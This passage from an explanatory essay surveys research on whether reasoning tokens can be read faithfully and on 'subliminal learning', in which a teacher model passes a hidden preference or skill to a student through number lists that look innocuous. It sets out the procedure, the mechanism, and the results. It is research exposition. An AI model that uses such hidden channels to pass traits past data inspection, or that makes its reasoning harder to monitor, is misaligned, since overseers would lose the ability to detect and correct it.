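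*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the group behind the maze study, objects to treating intermediate tokens as a record of thought. Valmeekam and colleagues more cautiously say that these tokens can have an interpretable meaning but don't have to. Their view fits the evidence better, because reading deployed models' reasoning has often led investigators to behaviour they could confirm in other ways. That would be surprising if the words usually had no connection with their ordinary meanings.

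In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. A model's reasoning can become harder to monitor because the model uses words with changed meanings, leaves out important things, or does more of the work without writing it down. An inspector would need to know which of these had happened to decide whether a better dictionary of the model's words would help.

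### Numbers that pass on a preference

Text can also have effects that its ordinary meaning doesn't explain. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, summarise the procedure as follows:

1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by telling it that it loves cats.
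2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without telling it about cats.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

A student model trained on the teacher's lists often says "cat", even though a person who reads the lists finds only numbers. Cloud and colleagues found this effect when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but generally not when they came from different ones.

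Cloud and colleagues explained this by the weights that the two models share at the start. A simplified version of the argument supposes that the teacher acquired its trait through a small change **Δ** to those weights. For a given list of numbers, let **J** be a table showing how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about **JΔ**. If the student takes a small training step of size η to reduce this difference, its weights move by about η**J**<sup>T</sup>**JΔ**. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's is

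**Δ** · (η**J**<sup>T</sup>**JΔ**) = η‖**JΔ**‖²,

which can't be negative. So when the student imitates the teacher's numbers, it tends to move in the teacher's direction, even though the numbers have nothing to do with cats. A student with different starting weights has a different **J**, so the argument gives no such guarantee.

The argument doesn't directly cover a teacher that has only been given a prompt, because its weights haven't changed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation that covers this case. Prompting the teacher is roughly equivalent to adding a direction to its activations, and the student learns to add a similar direction. Parts of this direction are specific to the model, which would explain why subliminal learning is weaker between different models.

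*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested how much the models need to have in common. It compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference, and counted how often the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control did.

| What the teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise for those students |
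|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia: starting weights, but not order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia: neither starting weights nor order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo: starting weights, but not training text | 37% | 2.1 points |
| OLMo: neither starting weights nor training text | 37% | 2.5 points |

Shared starting weights are therefore not strictly necessary. In both families, the effect was by far the strongest when teacher and student were the same model. Sharing only the starting weights still strengthened the effect in Pythia, but OLMo models that shared starting weights but not training text showed no stronger effect than models that shared neither. The largest rise between Pythia models that shared neither weights nor data order was 61.1 points, so a particular pair can show a strong effect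 even when the typical effect is weak.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar dependence for a skill. A student trained on a teacher's answers to ordinary instructions became better at counting letters. In one set-up, its accuracy reached 59.8%, a gain of 32.5 points. A student from a different base model scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. That student could learn the skill, since direct training on letter counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

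Even a student model that can acquire its teacher's trait may show it only in a setting that matches its training. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using an instruction that identified the student as ChatGPT. In testing, 97.9% of the student's answers mentioned a wolf under the same instruction, compared with 0.9% under an instruction that identified it as Qwen.

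They concluded that the whole effect is an artefact of LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model's weights instead of changing all of them. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They too found that LoRA made the effect stronger. One student named the cat 87% of the time after LoRA training, compared with 3% after full fine-tuning on the same amount of data. But full fine-tuning could also pass on the preference if the student had far more examples. Tang and colleagues also found the effect with full fine-tuning.

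The lists of numbers change the student's weights during training, and the change depends on the weights it already has. Nothing in these experiments suggests that the student decodes a message about cats, so it would be misleading to say that the numbers secretly mean "cat". The lists are an extreme case of a vehicle whose effect depends on its consumer, and an inspector can't predict that effect by reading the lists more carefully.

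Tang and colleagues recorded how often the teacher used each number at the start of its replies, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. In three small Pythia models, these lists passed on 40–92% as much of the preference as the teacher's own lists, but in OLMo models only 5–36%. So an inspector who could compare the teacher's numbers with the original model's might notice that the teacher used some too often. To find out that this had anything to do with cats, she would probably have to train a copy of the student and ask it about animals.
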